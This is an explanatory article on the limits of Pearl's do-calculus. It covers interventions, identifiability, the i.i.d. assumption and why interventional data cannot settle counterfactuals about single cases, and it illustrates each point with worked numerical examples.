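# Limits of the do-calculus for single cases and for data that are not i.i.d.

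## Units, interventions and the i.i.d. assumption

The do-calculus is a set of three rules for working out how a population would respond to an action, often from non-experimental data. The computer scientist Judea Pearl published the rules in 1995. Researchers in causal inference use them for questions such as how many patients would recover if everybody took a certain drug. The rules are much less help when the question is about one particular patient, or when the cases in the data influence one another, come from different populations or occur only once.

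A trial can settle whether aspirin relieves headaches in general by giving the tablet to a random half of a large group, giving the others nothing, and comparing the results. Whether my headache would have gone yesterday without the aspirin is a question about a single case, and nobody can go back and withhold the tablet to find out. Pearl puts nearly the same two questions on different levels in a short note, *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, arguing that an experimenter who has treated people with a drug cannot re-run the experiment on the same people untreated.

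A unit is a single case, such as a patient, firm or household, at a particular time. Imbens and Rubin (2015) count a person with a headache on two different days as two units, because the person's sensitivity to aspirin can change and one headache may start out worse than the other.

### A causal model of a headache

A structural causal model is a formal description of how each unit comes by its outcome. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four parts:

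- the variables inside the model;
- the background factors, written U, which are everything outside the model that makes units differ;
- one function for each inside variable, which fixes its value from its direct causes and from background factors;
- a probability distribution P(U), which gives the share of the population with each combination of background factors.

A particular value u stands for one unit in its circumstances. Given u, the functions determine everything else about that unit.

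Let X be 1 if a person with a headache takes aspirin and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the headache is gone an hour later and 0 if it is still there. The model has two functions:

X = U_X

Y = f(X, U_Y)

U_X is whatever leads the person to take the tablet or not. U_Y is the kind of headache. Suppose there are three kinds. Mild headaches go within the hour anyway, responsive ones go only with aspirin, and severe ones stay whatever the person does. Here are invented numbers for 100 such headaches.

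| Kind of headache | Person takes aspirin | Person does not | Outcome with aspirin | Outcome without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10 | 40 | gone | gone |
| Responsive | 20 | 10 | gone | still there |
| Severe | 20 | 0 | still there | still there |

The equals sign in each of the two functions means that the right-hand side produces the left, not the reverse. Pearl (2010), in *The Foundations of Causal Inference*, gives the example of a disease of severity x and a symptom of severity y, with y = βx + u_Y. Rearranging the equation to put x on the left is valid algebra, but it makes it look as if the symptom produced the disease. A causal diagram removes this ambiguity by using a point for each variable and an arrow from X to Y whenever X appears in the function for Y. The headache diagram has one arrow, from aspirin to relief, and none from relief to aspirin, since how the headache feels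 an hour later cannot affect whether the person took the tablet. As Pearl stresses, the assumptions lie in the missing arrows, because a missing arrow rules an effect out, whereas an arrow only allows for an effect, which could turn out to be zero.

An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable from outside. In the model, it replaces that variable's function. Under do(X = 1), X = 1 replaces X = U_X, while the function for Y and the background factors stay the same. People who would have skipped the tablet now take it, and they still have the same kind of headache. The value of Y for unit u after this replacement is a potential outcome, written Y_1(u) under do(X = 1) and Y_0(u) under do(X = 0). The last two columns of the table list these potential outcomes.

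The interventional distribution, P(y | do(x)), adds up the potential outcomes over the population:

P(y | do(x)) = the sum of P(u) over every u for which Y_x(u) = y

If all 100 people take aspirin, the 50 mild headaches and the 30 responsive ones go away, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.8. If nobody takes it, only the mild ones go away, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) is 0.5. Aspirin raises the share of people who get relief by 30 percentage points.

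Observing the same 100 people without intervening would suggest the opposite. Of the 50 who took aspirin, 30 lost their headache (60%), compared with 40 of the 50 who did not take it (80%). Aspirin looks harmful because people with mild headaches mostly don't take it. This is confounding, meaning that the background factors that affect who gets the treatment are related to those that affect the outcome. In a diagram, a dashed double-headed arrow between X and Y marks possible confounding.

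Confounding can also make a harmful treatment look beneficial. Bareinboim and colleagues invent a disease and a drug that doctors tend to prescribe to patients with high blood pressure. Only patients with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Among patients who got the drug, 74% survive, against 32% of those who did not, so the drug appears to save lives. But 25% would survive if a health official gave it to everyone, compared with 40% if the official gave it to no one.

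### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three layers, and each has its own kind of formula.

Seeing is the layer of plain observation. Its formula is P(y | x), the share of units with outcome y among those that happen to have X = x. The 60% and 80% in the headache example are such shares.

The doing layer covers probabilities under intervention, P(y | do(x)). The 80% and 50% belong to this layer, as does the question "Does aspirin relieve headaches?"

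The imagining layer concerns what would have happened. Its formula, P(y_x | x', y'), is the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x' and the outcome was in fact y'. In the case of yesterday's headache, the person took aspirin and the headache went. The probability that it would have gone without the tablet is P(Y_0 = 1 | X = 1, Y = 1). The table contains 30 headaches with that history, 10 mild and 20 responsive. Only the mild ones would have gone anyway, so the probability is one third. This is lower than the 50% for people in general who go without aspirin, because headaches with this history include no severe ones and a smaller share of mild ones.

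An intervention can have no effect on average even when a different action would have changed the outcome in a particular case. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, borrow an example from an earlier textbook in which you are offered $10,000 if you correctly predict a coin toss. You say heads and lose. Saying heads is as good a policy as saying tails, so the average effect of one guess rather than the other is zero. But because you said heads and lost, the coin must have landed tails, and saying tails would have won you the $10,000.

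The two layers also require different information. For P(y | do(x)), we only need to know how often each outcome occurs under one treatment at a time, which statisticians call marginal information. The one-third figure depended on the joint distribution of the potential outcomes, which describes how often relief with aspirin and relief without it occur together in the same unit. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) uses this ordering to classify causal quantities, from marginal to joint to individual-level information. A model that suffices to answer questions about imagining also suffices for the others, but Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the reverse fails for almost every structural causal model.

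### The outcome that nobody observes

The last two columns of the headache table are both filled in only because the example is invented. In a real study, each row would have one entry and one blank. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference: we cannot observe both potential outcomes on the same unit, so we cannot observe the effect of a treatment on that unit. For example, if a fourth-grader spends the year on a new arithmetic programme, we cannot observe the score the child would have got on the standard one.

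Holland described two general ways around the problem. One, which Holland called the scientific solution, is to assume that units, or the same object at different moments, are alike in the ways that matter. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. They would have little reason to assume this if the light had been going on and off by itself all evening. The assumption is often reasonable for laboratory equipment and light switches, and much less so for a person's headaches, but no experiment can prove it for the unit in question.

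The statistical solution gives up the single unit and goes after the average. It relies on a piece of arithmetic:

average of [Y_1(u) − Y_0(u)] = average of Y_1(u) − average of Y_0(u)

The left side involves both potential outcomes of each unit, but each average on the right involves only one, so the two averages can be estimated from different people. If the researcher assigns the treatment at random, the treated people are a fair sample for the average of Y_1 and the untreated people for the average of Y_0. Random assignment is in effect a physical version of do(x), because it replaces whatever would otherwise decide who gets the treatment.

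An average effect can be a poor guide to the effect on a particular person. Imbens and Rubin imagine four patients who would live 1, 6, 1 and 8 more years on a drug, and 7, 5, 5 and 7 more years after surgery. Surgery adds two years on average, but it adds six years for one patient and four for another, and shortens the lives of the other two by a year each. Holland wrote that the average may be "irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it" if the effects vary a good deal and the interest is in one unit. The average does apply to each person if the treatment has the same effect on everyone. A researcher can partly check for this by comparing average effects across subgroups. If they differ, the effect is not constant, but it may still vary between people if they agree.

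### What data can fix

A quantity is identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. In Pearl's formal definition, this means that any two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same distribution of data also give the same value for the quantity. One pair of models that meets these conditions but gives different values is enough to show that the quantity is not identifiable.

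The headache example gives such a pair. Suppose an observer records only who took aspirin and whose headache went away. The counts are 30 for aspirin and relief, 20 for aspirin and no relief, 40 for no aspirin and relief, and 10 for no aspirin and no relief. Two models predict exactly these counts. In the table's model, aspirin raises the chance of relief from 50% to 80%. In the other model, people decide whether to take aspirin by tossing a coin, regardless of the kind of headache they have, and aspirin lowers the chance of relief from 80% to 60%. Ten million more records of the same sort would not help decide between them, because both models predict those records equally well.

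The observer can rule out the table's model if they are entitled to assume that U_X and U_Y are independent, meaning that what leads people to take aspirin has nothing to do with the kind of headache they have. Then the people who take aspirin have the same mix of headaches as everybody else, so P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x). The do-calculus handles less obvious cases, where a researcher has a causal diagram with some confounding and wants to know whether P(y | do(x)) is still identifiable.

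All of this assumes that the researcher knows the distribution of the data, but the researcher has only a finite list of units. Researchers usually get from the units to the distribution by assuming that the units are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), which means that each unit is a separate draw from the same distribution. Ten throws of one coin are i.i.d. because no throw affects another and the chance of heads is the same each time, even if the coin is bent and that chance is 70%. If ten coins are known to be bent to different degrees and each is thrown once, the throws are independent but not identically distributed. Cards drawn from a pack without replacement are not independent, since a king on the first draw makes a king on the second less likely.

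In a structural causal model, the i.i.d. assumption means that each unit's u is drawn independently from the same P(U), and the same functions turn u into X and Y. Researchers can therefore estimate P(y | x) from proportions in a large sample, and expect a P(y | do(x)) derived from that sample to hold for new people from the same population. Most analyses also assume no interference, meaning that one unit's treatment does not affect another unit's outcome. This assumption fails if, for example, a person's headache lasts longer because an untreated roommate keeps complaining. They also assume a single version of the treatment, so "aspirin" cannot cover both a fresh tablet and a stale one with a weaker effect.

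Rabel and Runge (2026), in *Symmetries and Causality*, argue that describing a problem with structural causal models or potential outcomes already assumes i.i.d. data, and that this limits which questions researchers can pose. In their example, the owner of a production line with three repeating steps wants to replace one step with an upgraded version and know how the line will perform after four rounds. The owner has a log of the running line, where each reading depends on the one before, and two sets of repeated test results for the new step, one of them from an experiment. Engineers would learn each step from whichever data contain it and join the steps together. But none of the three datasets is a sample from the upgraded line, and together they are not a sample from any one population. Researchers have usually dealt with such cases by adding variables that record where each data point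 came from, so that the enlarged problem is i.i.d. again. Rabel and Runge instead drop the assumption. The rules of the do-calculus do not carry over to their framework, so they have to develop new methods for identification.

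## What the do-calculus derives and where it relies on i.i.d. units

The three rules of the do-calculus do not refer to units or samples. Working through a derivation helps show where they depend on i.i.d. data.

Each rule gives a condition under which two probabilities containing do(·) are equal. To check the condition, we delete certain arrows from the causal diagram and see whether the remaining ones still connect two sets of variables. A researcher uses the rules to rewrite P(y | do(x)) until no do is left. The result contains only ordinary probabilities, which the researcher can estimate from observational data.

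### When a diagram connects two variables

Suppose doctors at a hospital decide who gets a treatment. Let Z be 1 if a patient is severely ill and 0 if mildly ill. Let X be 1 if the patient gets the treatment, and Y be 1 if the patient recovers. Severity affects both treatment and recovery, and treatment affects recovery, so the causal graph has the arrows Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y.

A path is any chain of arrows that joins two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Two paths join treatment and recovery, X → Y and X ← Z → Y. On the second path, getting the treatment is a sign of severe illness, and so of a lower chance of recovery. If we already know how ill the patient is, we learn nothing more about recovery through this path, and we say that Z blocks it.

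The opposite holds where two arrowheads meet. The path is closed until we learn something about the variable where they meet or about one of its effects. Suppose a ward admits only people with flu or a broken leg, so that the arrows are flu → admission ← broken leg. In the town as a whole, people with flu are no more or less likely than others to have a broken leg. But on the ward, anyone without flu must have a broken leg.

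A set of variables W d-separates Y from Z, written (Y ⫫ Z | W), if W blocks every path between them.

### The three rules

*Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) states the rules for any non-overlapping sets of variables X, Y, Z and W in a diagram without directed cycles, so the letters can stand for variables other than treatment, recovery and severity.

Rule 1 is for adding or dropping an observation:

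P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

provided that (Y ⫫ Z | X, W) holds in the diagram without the arrows into X.

We delete the arrows into X because setting X cuts it off from its usual causes. If X and W d-separate Z from Y in the remaining graph, then once we set X and observe W, learning Z does not change the probability of Y.

Rule 2 is for exchanging an action and an observation:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

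provided that (Y ⫫ Z | X, W) holds in the diagram without the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.

Deleting the arrows out of Z removes the causal paths from Z, so any open path that remains between Z and Y is a source of confounding. If no open path remains, Y has the same distribution among units that happen to have Z = z as among units for which Z is set to z. A randomised trial is the simplest case, because only chance determines who gets the treatment.

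Rule 3 is for adding or dropping an action:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

provided that (Y ⫫ Z | X, W) holds in the diagram without the arrows into X and the arrows into Z(W).

Here Z(W) means the members of Z that are not direct or indirect causes of anything in W once the arrows into X are removed. The rule covers actions that have no effect on Y. An example shows why Pearl excluded causes of W from Z(W). Suppose doctors give a completely inert drug mostly to severe patients, and W is the amount of the drug in a patient's blood. If an official makes everybody take the drug, a blood test gives no information about severity. If the doctors decide who takes it, a high reading suggests a severe patient, who is less likely to recover. So we can't drop the action while conditioning on the blood test, even though the drug has no effect on recovery.

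Rules 2 and 3 are enough on their own. Huang and Valtorta (2006) point out in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* that whenever Rule 1 applies, we can get the same result by using Rule 2 to turn the observation into an action and Rule 3 to delete the action.

### Deriving the adjustment formula

Back in the hospital, we want P(y | do(x)), the share of patients who would recover if everybody got treatment x. Ordinary probability lets us split this by severity, where Σ_z means adding up over the values of z:

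P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x))

Rule 3 removes the do from the last factor. If we delete the arrow into X, the only path left between X and Z is X → Y ← Z, and it is closed because two arrowheads meet at Y. Treating people does not change how ill they were on arrival:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z)

Rule 2 turns the other do(x) into an observation. If we delete the arrow out of X, only X ← Z → Y is left, and Z blocks it. Among equally ill patients, those whom the doctors chose to treat recover as often as they would if an official had ordered the treatment for everyone:

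P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

This is the adjustment formula. For example, suppose that half of 1,000 patients are severely ill, and that doctors treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. Among mild patients, 90% recover with treatment and 80% without it. Among severe patients, 50% recover with treatment and 30% without it.

| Illness | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
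|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 90 | 400 | 320 |
| Severe | 400 | 200 | 100 | 30 |
| All | 500 | 290 | 500 | 350 |

In the raw figures, 0.58 of the treated recover against 0.70 of the untreated, so the treatment looks harmful. The adjustment formula gives

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55

and the treatment raises recovery by 15 percentage points. The two calculations use the same four recovery rates and differ only in the weights. The raw 0.58 is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8, because 80% of the treated patients were severely ill, whereas only half of all patients are.

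More generally, Pearl showed that the formula holds for any set Z that contains nothing X affects and that blocks every path beginning with an arrow into X, which he called a back-door path. The formula also needs some units of every kind in each treatment group. If the doctors had treated every severe patient, nobody could have estimated the 0.3. In the invented headache table, everyone with a severe headache took aspirin, so a researcher who recorded the kind of headache still couldn't use the formula.

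The rules can also help when nobody has measured the confounder. Pearl's example is a gene that some people suspected of causing both a craving for nicotine and lung cancer. Suppose that smoking (X) causes cancer (Y) only through tar in the lungs (Z), and that the gene does not affect tar except through smoking. Rule 2 gives the effect of smoking on tar directly, as P(z | x). The effect of tar on cancer comes from the adjustment formula, with smoking as the variable to adjust for, because smoking blocks the path that runs through the gene. To join the two, we use Rule 2 to turn the observation of tar into an action, and then Rule 3 to drop the action on smoking, which makes no further difference once tar is fixed. The result is known as the front-door formula:

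P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)

The gene does not appear in the formula, but deriving it requires assuming that smoking has no other route to cancer, which observational data usually can't confirm.

### Do the rules find every answer?

Someone who fails to derive an effect with the rules may have missed a derivation, or none may exist. Pearl had similar trouble with a four-variable diagram, the "napkin graph". Bareinboim and colleagues quote his recollection of trying every favourite shortcut until Bareinboim suggested the do-calculus, which gave the effect in a few lines.

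In 1995 Pearl left open whether the three rules were enough to derive every identifiable effect. Shpitser and Pearl (2006), in *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*, and Huang and Valtorta (2006) independently proved that the rules are complete for effects computed from observational data. If the diagram and the distribution of the observed variables determine P(y | do(x)), then some sequence of the rules, together with ordinary probability, gives a formula for it.

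Huang and Valtorta's proof starts from an algorithm they had already shown finds a formula whenever one exists. The algorithm uses two operations: summing out variables that have no effect on the rest, and splitting a distribution into factors, one for each group of variables connected by unmeasured causes. Huang and Valtorta derived both operations from Rules 2 and 3, so anything the algorithm can compute can also be derived by the rules. When the algorithm fails, the effect is not identifiable, as in the headache diagram once it includes a dashed arrow for confounding.

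In 2006, Shpitser and Pearl also gave an incorrect test for telling from the diagram when the algorithm fails. The test implied that whenever the effect of setting several variables together is identifiable, so is the effect of setting only some of them. Shpitser (2023), in *When does the ID algorithm fail?*, gave a counterexample in which the effect of setting two variables is identifiable but the effect of setting just one of them is not. Shpitser corrected the test, and the algorithm and the completeness result still stand.

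Other proofs extended completeness to more kinds of questions and data. Shpitser and Pearl's *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2006) covered effects within a subgroup, P(y | do(x), z). *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (Kivva, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2023) allowed any mixture of observational and experimental datasets, provided that in each dataset the researchers had set or recorded every observable variable in the diagram.

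In *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (November 2026) proved that the rules are no longer complete if each dataset may cover any selection of the variables. They first had to define completeness in general, because earlier proofs relied on a particular algorithm and could not be applied where no algorithm existed. In their definition, a problem consists of a diagram and a list of available distributions. The do-calculus is complete for a class of problems if, for every identifiable effect, some sequence of the three rules and standard probability operations turns the effect into an expression in the available distributions. The earlier results still hold under this definition.

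Their counterexample has four observed variables and one hidden one:

W ← X ← U → Z → T

For example, let U be job stress, which nobody records. Stress makes people sleep badly (X) and skip lunch (Z). Bad sleep leads to coffee (W), and skipping lunch leads to an afternoon snack (T). Three surveys of one population cover sleep and lunch, sleep and snacks, and lunch and coffee. The target is P(w, t), the share of people who both drink coffee and have a snack. It involves no intervention, but no survey covers both coffee and snacks.

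The surveys do settle it. Coffee depends on the other variables only through sleep, so

P(z, w) = Σ_x P(w | x) P(x, z)

The surveys give P(z, w) and P(x, z), so we have linear equations for P(w | x). We solve them and substitute the solution into P(w, t) = Σ_x P(w | x) P(x, t). If sleep and lunch are unrelated, the equations have many solutions, but all of them give the same P(w, t).

The rules can't supply a single formula here. Suppose each variable is a yes or no, and half the people say yes to each. Then the correlation between coffee and snacks equals the sleep–snack correlation times the lunch–coffee correlation, divided by the sleep–lunch correlation. If these are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the answer is 0.05. If sleep and lunch are unrelated, all three of these correlations are zero and the formula gives zero divided by zero, although the right answer is zero. A do-calculus derivation uses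 only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and must end in one expression that works for every model with the given diagram. Kivva and colleagues prove that no such expression exists in this case.

The proof depends on including the models in which sleep and lunch are unrelated. A researcher who could rule those out could use the ratio of correlations as a formula. Even without a formula, anybody can solve the linear equations, so this is a weakness of the rules and not a lack of information in the data. The example also falls outside Rabel and Runge's conditions for using the do-calculus. Besides i.i.d. data and do(x) interventions, they require that researchers record each variable for every unit or for none, but pooling the three surveys would leave two blanks for every person.

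### One regime and one representative unit

Every expression that the rules handle has the form P(y | do(x), w), sometimes without the do(x) or the w. The do(x) applies to everything in the expression, including w:

P(y | do(x), w) = P(y, w | do(x)) / P(w | do(x))

Suppose W records whether a patient has a fever on the second day. Then P(recovery | do(treatment), fever) is the probability of recovery among the patients who would have a fever on the second day if everybody got the treatment. These may not be the same patients who would have a fever if nobody got it.

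We can't use do-notation to ask what would have happened otherwise. For example, if someone took an aspirin yesterday (X = 1) and their headache went away (Y = 1), we might try to write the probability that it would have gone away without aspirin as P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0), X = 1, Y = 1). But under do(X = 0) nobody takes aspirin, so the condition X = 1 has probability zero and the expression is undefined. Leaving out X = 1 gives P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0), Y = 1), which is always 1, whatever aspirin does, because both Ys now refer to the outcome without aspirin. To distinguish the actual outcome from the imagined one, we need both Y_1 (the outcome with aspirin) and Y_0 (the outcome without it) in the same expression, and such expressions need their own rules.

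A derivation can multiply probabilities from different regimes, as the front-door derivation does when it combines the effect of smoking on tar with the effect of tar on cancer. But each factor is a share of the population under one regime, and the product doesn't determine which outcomes go together in the same person.

The notation also has no symbol for a particular unit, because P(y | do(x)) is an average over all units. In the hospital, 0.70 is the chance of recovery under treatment for a patient picked at random, and 0.50 is the chance for a severe patient picked at random. A severe patient who would recover regardless and one who would recover only with treatment are both assigned 0.50. Adding age or blood tests to w narrows the group, but the result is still the share of a group that would recover under treatment.

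### Where i.i.d. enters

The calculus therefore describes one representative unit, but the data come from many units and the decision may concern another. Three assumptions connect the representative unit to the others, and the hospital example relies on all three.

The derivation assumes that no arrows run between units. The hospital diagram shows three variables for one patient, so the full diagram for 1,000 patients would be 1,000 copies of the same triangle, with no arrow from one copy to another. We were looking at only one copy when we deleted the arrow out of X and found a single path left. If the disease were infectious, there would be arrows from one patient's treatment to another's recovery, and the triangle would not show the paths they create. It would also be unclear whether do(X = 1) meant treating this patient or treating everybody. Without such arrows, 0.70 is the correct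 answer in both cases.

Each unit's U is an independent draw from one distribution, which the researcher knows or can estimate. The derivation ends with P(y | x, z) and P(z) and takes both as given. Pearl explained identifiability as being able to estimate an effect consistently from an ever larger sample "randomly drawn from the joint distribution". The 0.9 for mild patients with treatment, for example, comes from 100 people. If they are independent draws, the typical error in that figure is about 3 percentage points and would fall to 1 point with 900 people. If they all had the same exceptionally good nurse, adding more of that nurse's patients would not reduce the resulting error.

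Independence also means that, once we know the distribution, other patients' records do not change the 0.9, even if the patient in the next bed dies.

Independence between one patient's U and another's is a different condition from independence between U_X and U_Y within each patient. The latter rules out confounding, and the standard framework for i.i.d. data also assumes it, as *Do Finetti* (2024) sets out. The do-calculus does not require it, since a dashed arrow in the graph marks where it fails. The graph has no mark for dependence between patients.

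A doctor who relies on the 0.70 for the next patient assumes that this patient is another draw from the same P(U), and that the same functions turn u into treatment and recovery. The adjustment formula weights recovery rates by the mix of patients in the data. In a hospital where 80% of patients are severely ill, treating everybody would lead to a recovery rate of 0.58, not 0.70, even if the rates at each level of severity were the same. Both hospitals would have the same diagram, so checking it wouldn't reveal the difference. For something that exists only once, such as a country's economy in a particular year, it isn't obvious what population it would be drawn from.

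## Why interventional data do not settle what would have happened to one unit

A patient took a treatment yesterday and did not recover, and the family asks whether the patient would have recovered without it. Even if the hospital had run a perfect trial and knew the exact recovery rates with and without the treatment, it could not answer the family's question. The first difficulty is stating that question formally.

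### Two worlds in one expression

In Pearl's notation the question has the form P(y_x | x′, y′), where x′ is the patient's actual treatment and y′ the actual outcome. As with aspirin, P(y | do(x), x′, y′) does not express this question, because do(x) applies to the conditions too. In that expression, x′ and y′ would describe the world after the intervention, not what happened to the patient.

The do-operator can't express some counterfactual averages either. UC Irvine's *CS295 Class6 2023* (2023), a set of lecture slides, describes a driver who took Sepulveda Boulevard, spent an hour on the road and wonders how long the freeway would have taken. The average driving time given do(freeway) and a driving time of one hour is one hour, even if the freeway was empty that day, because the condition applies to the freeway trip. With subscripts, we can ask for the average of Y_freeway given that Y_Sepulveda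 was one hour. This still differs from the average of Y_freeway among drivers who chose Sepulveda and took an hour, because the choice can also be informative, for example if the driver had heard about a crash on the freeway.

Bareinboim and colleagues define a formal language for each of Pearl's three layers. In the language of doing, one probability can cover many variables, but they must all belong to the same world. The language of imagining also has probabilities that join variables from different worlds, and the family's question needs one:

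P(Y_0 = 1 | X = 1, Y = 0) = P(Y_0 = 1, X = 1, Y = 0) / P(X = 1, Y = 0)

The denominator is the share of patients who took the treatment and did not recover, which the hospital can calculate. The numerator is the share who took it, did not recover, and would have recovered without it.

This doesn't yet prove that experiments leave the question open, because a richer notation sometimes adds nothing. For example, we can ask whether a patient would have survived on a drug if their blood pressure had stayed at the level it would have had without the drug. This puts one counterfactual inside another, but Bareinboim and colleagues show that we can always rewrite such statements without the nesting. Some combination of do-expressions might likewise give the number the family wants.

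### Two pills with the same trial results

Two small models show that no such combination exists. Let U be a fair coin, so U = 1 for half the patients. A separate fair coin determines who takes a pill (X = 1), and Y = 1 means recovery.

Model A: Y = U

Model B: Y = 1 if X and U differ, and Y = 0 if they are the same

| U | Share of patients | Model A, no pill | Model A, pill | Model B, no pill | Model B, pill |
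|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | half | no recovery | no recovery | no recovery | recovery |
| 1 | half | recovery | recovery | recovery | no recovery |

In model A the pill does nothing. In model B half the patients recover only if they take it, and the other half only if they don't.

Observational data are the same in both cases. A quarter of the patients take the pill and recover, a quarter take it and don't recover, and the patients who don't take it split the same way. Experiments don't distinguish the cases either. Half the patients recover if everyone takes the pill, and half recover if nobody does. Intervening on recovery does not affect the coin flip that decides whether a patient takes the pill.

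Suppose a patient took the pill and did not recover. In model A, this patient must have U = 0, so the probability that they would have recovered without the pill is 0. In model B, the patient must have U = 1, so that probability is 1. The interventional probability, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)), is 0.5 in both models, which is wrong for this patient in both. Any formula built from do-expressions has the same inputs in both models, so it gives the same output and must be wrong in at least one of them. Bareinboim and colleagues give a nearly identical example of a patient who takes a treatment and dies, and point out that who or what is to blame depends on which model is true.

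The 0.5 is the probability for a patient newly drawn from the population, with a new toss of U. The family's patient already has a U, which is the same with or without the pill, so Y_0 and Y_1 both depend on one coin toss. In model B, half of all patients would recover with the pill and not without it. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, note that, in a model of the same kind, multiplying the two separate probabilities gives a quarter instead. The 0.5 would be right for the family's patient if each patient's Y_0 and Y_1 came from two independent coins, but a trial would give the same results in that case.

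Each patient either recovers whether or not they take the pill, recovers in neither case, recovers only with the pill, or recovers only without it. The shares of patients with these four response patterns add up to 100%, so describing the population takes three numbers. A trial gives only two, the recovery rates with and without the pill. *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) notes that anyone who could identify how common each response pattern is could also identify every counterfactual.

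An interventional probability describes a random member of the whole population, and the unit in question may also belong to a group with different chances. In an example invented by Bareinboim and colleagues, 25% of people would survive a disease if everyone got the drug. Among the patients who went without the drug and died, only about 2% would have survived on it. Few of them were resistant to the disease, because doctors had already given the drug to most of the resistant patients. Bareinboim and colleagues could calculate the 2% because they had specified the model's functions themselves.

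### Would a better experiment help?

*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) joins many pairs like X and Y into one system, in which each pair follows either model A or model B. Twenty pairs allow 2^20, or about a million, different systems. All of these systems give the same results when an experimenter fixes any combination of the variables, but any two differ on at least one counterfactual. Interventional data therefore leave one yes-or-no fact undetermined for each pair. If each of the 20 outcomes may depend on any selection of the 20 causes, 400 such facts are undetermined.

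Emadi also builds a system in which observation alone does not determine 400 facts about interventions. Twenty experiments are enough to determine all of them, but no number of experiments can determine the counterfactual facts.

These results cover experiments that set the variables inside the model. Somebody who could hold U fixed while switching X would find out which model was right, since Y would stay the same in model A and flip in model B. Holland's light switch example assumes that U stays fixed in this way. Giving a patient the pill one week and not the next would also tell the models apart if the patient's U stayed the same, but the trial can't show that it does.

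The argument doesn't depend on the pill in Model B helping exactly as many people as it harms. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* describes two subgroups in which 40% of people survive without a treatment and 60% with it.

| Out of 100 people | First subgroup | Second subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Survive only with the treatment | 20 | 50 |
| Survive only without it | 0 | 30 |
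| Survive either way | 40 | 10 |
| Die either way | 40 | 10 |

Suppose someone takes the treatment in a trial and dies. The interventional probability of death under treatment is 40% in both subgroups. In the subgroup where the treatment harms no one, this person would have died anyway. In the other, 30 of every 40 people who die when treated would have lived without the treatment, so the probability that this person would have lived without it is 75%.

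### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

To find out how unusual it is for models to share all their experimental results but differ on single cases, Bareinboim and colleagues first define when this cannot happen. For a given model, one layer collapses to a lower one if every model of the same variables that agrees with the given model on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher one. If the counterfactual layer collapsed to the interventional one, a researcher could run every experiment, write down any model that reproduced the results, and use it to compute correct counterfactuals, even if the model itself was wrong.

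The Causal Hierarchy Theorem is that, for almost every structural causal model, no layer collapses to a lower one. To define "almost every", Bareinboim and colleagues count models that give all the same counterfactual answers as one, and represent each by a list of probabilities, which they treat as a point in a space. The points where any collapse happens have a total volume of zero, so a model picked at random from a smooth distribution over this space has probability zero of being one of them.

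In some models, though, interventional data do settle what would have happened to each unit. If X is a fair coin and Y = X, every unit with X set to 1 has Y = 1, and every unit with X set to 0 has Y = 0, so experiments determine both outcomes for every unit. Ibeling and Icard point out that the same is true of any fully deterministic model. The step from observation to intervention has no such exceptions, since Bareinboim and colleagues prove that observational data alone never determine all the effects of interventions in any model.

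The proof for the higher step changes the model without changing the result of any experiment. Suppose some patients recover with or without a pill and others never recover. Now suppose we change 1% of the population from each group, so that those who always recovered recover only with the pill and those who never recovered recover only without it. The recovery rates with and without the pill stay the same, but the pill helps an extra 1% of patients and harms another 1%. Ibeling and Icard give a worked example of this kind. Bareinboim and colleagues make a similar change in the general case by swapping a small share of potential outcomes, which is possible in almost every model.

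Ibeling and Icard prove the companion result that researchers can't verify any assumption that would let them infer every counterfactual from experiments, even with samples from every conceivable experiment. They call a hypothesis verifiable if there is a series of tests that, with more and more data, becomes certain to accept the hypothesis when it is true, and whose rate of false acceptance stays below a fixed limit when it is false. A hypothesis is verifiable only if it corresponds to an open region, but the cases where experiments settle every counterfactual form what topologists call a meager set, which contains no open region. The result holds even if researchers know the order in which the variables occur.

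For example, researchers often assume monotonicity, meaning that a treatment harms no one. A trial could refute this by showing that fewer people survive with the treatment. But if survival rises from 40% to 60%, the assumption may be true, as in the first subgroup in the table, or false, as in the second. A larger trial would not show which.

### What the theorem leaves possible

Bareinboim and colleagues add that causal inference is still possible, because the theorem concerns data without added assumptions, and an assumption can rule out the rival models. The hospital's causal diagram ruled them out for the step from seeing to doing. If the family were entitled to assume that the pill harms no one, they could rule out model B and would know that the patient would not have recovered without the pill.

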